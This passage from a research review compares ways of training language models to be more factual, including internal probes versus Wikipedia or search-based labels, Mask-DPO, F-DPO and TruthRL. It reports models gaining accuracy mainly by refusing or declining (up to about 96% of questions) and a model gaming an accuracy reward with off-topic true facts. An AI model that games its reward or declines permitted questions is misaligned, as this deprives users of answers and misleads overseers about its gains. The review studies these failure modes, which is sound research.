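The model's own filter did at least as well as the Wikipedia filter in every row, even though more of the claims it kept were false. The third model, Gemma, followed the same pattern. MiniCheck also scored the final texts, which should have favoured the Wikipedia filter.

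Lucky guesses are a likely explanation, because the Wikipedia filter keeps a guess that happens to be right, while the probe would probably reject it. Consistent with this, the claims that only the Wikipedia filter kept were usually longer and more detailed, and filtering with the probe generally helped most on subjects that appear rarely in web text. Training on Wikipedia's own text did worse than either filter, as the earlier findings on unfamiliar facts suggest it would.

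The gains came with a large loss of detail. Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to between 10 and 11, and the model refused 29% of the requests. Each biography had roughly 19 correct claims and 44 wrong ones before training, and 8 correct and 2 or 3 wrong afterwards. Keeping random claims produced about half of the gain in accuracy on biographies, so much of that gain came from writing less. On medical terms, Mistral refused 18% of requests with its own filter and 3% with the Wikipedia filter, which may account for some of the difference there.

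### How few trusted labels are enough?

The model's own filter still needed some outside labels. The probe was trained on MiniCheck's labels for texts about 250 people, 151 plots or 199 medical terms, and then labelled texts about 7,207 people, 2,257 plots or 500 terms. A Mistral biography contains dozens of claims, so the texts about 250 people provided thousands of labelled claims. That is far fewer than the 2.5 million examples used in SK-Tuning, though even fewer might also work.

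These few labels may explain why the result differs from that of Tian and colleagues, whose confidence labels used no trusted answers and performed worse than labels based on Wikipedia. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as whether the model was trained on filtered claims or ranked texts.

Li, Wang and colleagues, whose P(True) experiment led to a collapse in recall, use outside evidence only once. Their 14-billion-parameter model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program checks the claims against Wikipedia. The checked claims supply both the checklist and the claim-scoring model described earlier, so reinforcement learning then needs no searches. The researchers compared this method, KLCF, with other rewards on a model that had already been through SFT:

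| Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Answers preferred to the starting model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 76.0% | 40.3% | – |
| The model's own confidence (Intuitor) | 52.7% | 77.4% | 39.7% | 41.5% |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 55.7% | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |

Rewarding the model with FActScore raised its FActScore about twice as much as rewarding its confidence did. On LongFact, the two versions scored almost the same, and an automatic judge rated the FActScore version's answers lower. On LongWiki, the FActScore version scored 6.7 points higher in precision but 3.3 points lower in recall. KLCF did better overall mainly because it also rewarded coverage. Whether a reward counts omissions therefore matters at least as much as where the labels come from.

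KLCF took 20 hours to prepare. After that, scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with about 11 seconds and 52 searches for FActScore. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tying a model to what it already says could reinforce its mistakes, and they rely on the Wikipedia labels to limit this risk.

### Learning from single sentences

When DPO compares whole texts, it also rewards any errors in the preferred text and penalises any true statements in the rejected one. Suppose the preferred biography of Yo-Yo Ma gives his instrument and birthplace correctly but wrongly says he was born in 1960. The rejected biography also says that he plays the cello, but gets his birthplace and birth year wrong. DPO then makes "1960" more likely and penalises the true sentence about the cello.

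Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave such sentences out of the loss:

−log σ( β Σ_true log[π(s)/π_ref(s)] − β Σ_false log[π(s)/π_ref(s)] )

The first sum covers only the true sentences in the preferred text, and the second covers only the false sentences in the rejected text. Here π(s) is the probability of sentence s given the question and the sentences before it.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote the texts, and ANAH-v2, a separate model trained to find false sentences, labelled them. On new questions of the same kind as those used in training, the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 labelled correct rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. On the same questions, FActScore, which was not used in training, rose from 19.4% to 25.6%. The two measures count different things, so the smaller rise does not prove that Llama learned ANAH-v2's quirks, but it is the safer estimate of how much Llama's truthfulness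 improved.

On biographies, which were outside the training topics, FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Errors per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' Wikipedia-based method reached 38.0% on the same model with 15.9 correct facts per biography, so some readers would prefer its biographies. The main experiments did not measure helpfulness.

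Most of the gain came from the labels, since ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2's labels reached 68.4% on the first test. The score was only 59.4% when another model, InternLM, wrote the texts. In this experiment, outside evidence worked better for judging the model's texts than for writing them. When Llama wrote the preferred texts with a reference document in its prompt, the score fell to 39.4%, below that of the untrained model. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop. The document may also have introduced facts that Llama didn't know, which would make those texts unfamiliar training data.

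### When the labelling model also does the testing

F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each answer as factual or not. Most of the answers come from a public set of preference pairs rather than from the model being trained. A program swaps the two answers in any pair where the preferred one is false and the rejected one is true. A language model also creates more false answers by adding two or three subtle errors to correct ones.

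For pairs with one true and one false answer, the loss also demands a wider gap:

−log σ( β(m − λ) )

As before, m is the difference between the two log-ratios, and the main experiments set λ to 100. With β = 0.1, for example, ordinary DPO gives a pair a weight of 0.5 at the start and less than 0.01 once m reaches 50. F-DPO still gives it a weight of 0.99 at that point, so training keeps widening the gap between the true and false answers for much longer.

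On the method's own test set, the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4% with the method and to 30.2% with ordinary DPO. The rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini, which also labelled the training data, scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness rating rose from 4.8 to 7.1 with the method.

The improvement did not carry over to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate there rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 answers to 24, and its helpfulness rating fell from 8.2 to 8.0. Most of the other six models changed little on these prompts.

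GPT-4o-mini's scores also mix factual accuracy with safety. When a test prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the judge gave 1 out of 10 for factual accuracy to an answer that complied and 9 to one that refused. Some of the apparent fall in hallucinations may therefore come from more refusals. However, the judge's scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8).

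TruthfulQA provides a check that does not depend on GPT-4o-mini. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's MC1 (multiple-choice) score from 50.0% to 58.5%, but the model's written answers became slightly less similar to the true reference answers. GRATH showed a much larger gap between multiple-choice and written results.

### Known answers and the option to decline

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses known answers to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A language model checks whether each answer matches the known one. Training uses GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of sampled answers, so the effect of declining depends on the rest of the group. If two of eight answers are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is −3/8 and declining becomes more likely. With five right and two wrong,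 the average is 3/8 and declining becomes less likely.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B only on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on three other sets as well:

| Test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, with retrieved documents | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| CRAG, from memory | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 43.9% → 43.8% | 49.2% → 30.9% | 6.9% → 25.3% |
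| HotpotQA, from memory | 34.0% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 18.9% | 12.1% → 47.9% |
| MuSiQue, from memory | 10.5% → 8.2% | 64.7% → 16.0% | 24.8% → 75.8% |

When given documents, the model also learned to find more of the right answers. When answering from memory, it avoided about 20 wrong answers on CRAG for each right answer it lost. With Asaria and colleagues' confidence labels, the same model avoided only about 1.6 wrong answers for each right answer lost, though on different questions. The labels may not explain this gap, because Asaria and colleagues' answer-key labels did about as well as their confidence labels. Reinforcement learning may be better suited to the task than SFT because it lets the model try both answering and declining.

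Three different judges gave the trained model similar results on CRAG, so its scores don't depend on one particular judge. But the judge used in training matters a great deal. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model judge with a fixed rule for matching answers, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of the questions and answered none correctly. This would happen if the rule rejected correct answers because of their wording.

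With outside labels, performance also eventually declined over repeated rounds of DPO, much as GRATH's did with self-made labels. The score on CRAG (right answers minus wrong ones) rose to 28.0 in the third round and fell to 19.0 in the fourth.

### Rewards from a search engine

For long answers, a program can search the web for evidence on each claim while the model trains. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this at Meta with Llama 3.1 8B. If an answer contains T claims and the search supports F of them, the reward is

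F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · R

where R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first term measures accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. Results averaged over six tests show why accuracy alone isn't enough:

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
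| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second version scored best on the two factual measures, but the judge rated its answers lowest. In an early run, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore chose the last version as their main model. Its answers still became more detailed without the second term, perhaps because the first term gives longer answers slightly higher scores. One correct claim earns 1/2, while 50 correct claims earn 50/51.

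Training and the final tests used different models for checking but the same search-based procedure, VeriScore. Nobody checked the final answers by hand.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward on Qwen3-8B. The reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so errors fell from about 21 to 5. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were used to evaluate these results, while Qwen3-32B was the judge in training.

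The researchers also trained the model with VeriScore's share of supported claims as the reward. This lowered its AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it at 53.9. The average over ten tests of general ability was 61.6 before training and 62.2 after. The researchers' rule was to stop training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore version's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. They may not have applied the rule equally, so the comparison may slightly favor the all-or-nothing reward.

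The all-or-nothing reward discourages detailed answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims receives the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. Because every uncertain claim lowers the expected reward, only the penalty for deviating from the original model keeps the answers informative. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the model wrote very short answers.

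### Do outside labels teach new facts?

In most of these methods, the judge only labels the model's own claims as true or false, so training can select among claims the model might already make. The results for short answers are consistent with this. On PopQA, Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8%, mostly by getting the model to decline to answer. When they required it to guess, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after.

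Gu and colleagues argue that their training changed the model's knowledge and did more than make some answers more likely. They gave the trained and untrained models up to 256 attempts per question and had ANAH-v2 pick the best. The trained model stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 22.9 points with one attempt to 13.1 with 256. The untrained model also scored 81.0% with its best of 256 attempts, higher than the trained model's 70.7% with a single attempt. These results are explained at least as well by elicitation, in which training makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

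### New topics and larger models

Training on one subject usually helps with others. Mistral trained on plots with its own filter scored 68.6% on biographies, although it refused 44.5% of the requests. It scored 76.6% after training on biographies and 29.6% with no training. In 11 of 12 such tests with Mistral and Llama 2, the model's own filter beat the Wikipedia filter. One failure to transfer was Llama 2, which did worse on plots after training on medical terms with either filter than it did with no training.

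Gu and colleagues found that training on more topics helped more than training on more questions per topic. One question on each of 2,682 topics led to a score of 69.0%, while the same number of questions spread over 894 topics, three on each, led to 65.0%. Topics close to the test topics also helped more than distant ones (73.4% against 68.9%), but only when the researchers measured closeness by Llama's own internal representations. When they used another model's representations, the difference was less than one percentage point.

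Larger models also benefit, at least up to 70 billion parameters. With retrieved documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers on CRAG from 45.1% to 21.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 26.4% to 17.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. KLCF raised FActScore by 18 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 19 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.

### When internal labels are worth keeping

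The clearest reason to use internal labels is that a confidence score or a probe needs far less computing power than checking answers against outside evidence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds, but the checking alone required 32 high-end graphics cards, as many as updating the model did.

Internal labels also make sense where outside evidence is missing. A search engine can't check claims about a company's unpublished records, and sending it those claims could reveal private information. A new field may have no reference text. Missing evidence can also make outside checks wrong. An all-or-nothing reward accepts a false claim if no page contradicts it, and a reward for supported claims penalises a true claim if no page mentions it. When no source settles a question, an internal label may be the only one available, but nobody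 can tell whether it is right. Training the model to express doubt is probably safer in those cases than training it to prefer one answer.

The main argument against internal labels is still that they mark a model's misconceptions as true. They also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. Newman and colleagues warn that a model with less knowledge about people of some genders or races might learn to refuse requests about them more often. Their successful probe depended on checked examples from the same subject area.

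A developer in a private field could get such examples from experts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer, so checking one text about each of 250 subjects would cost about $1,000. Specialists would charge more, but this would still cost much less than checking thousands of texts.
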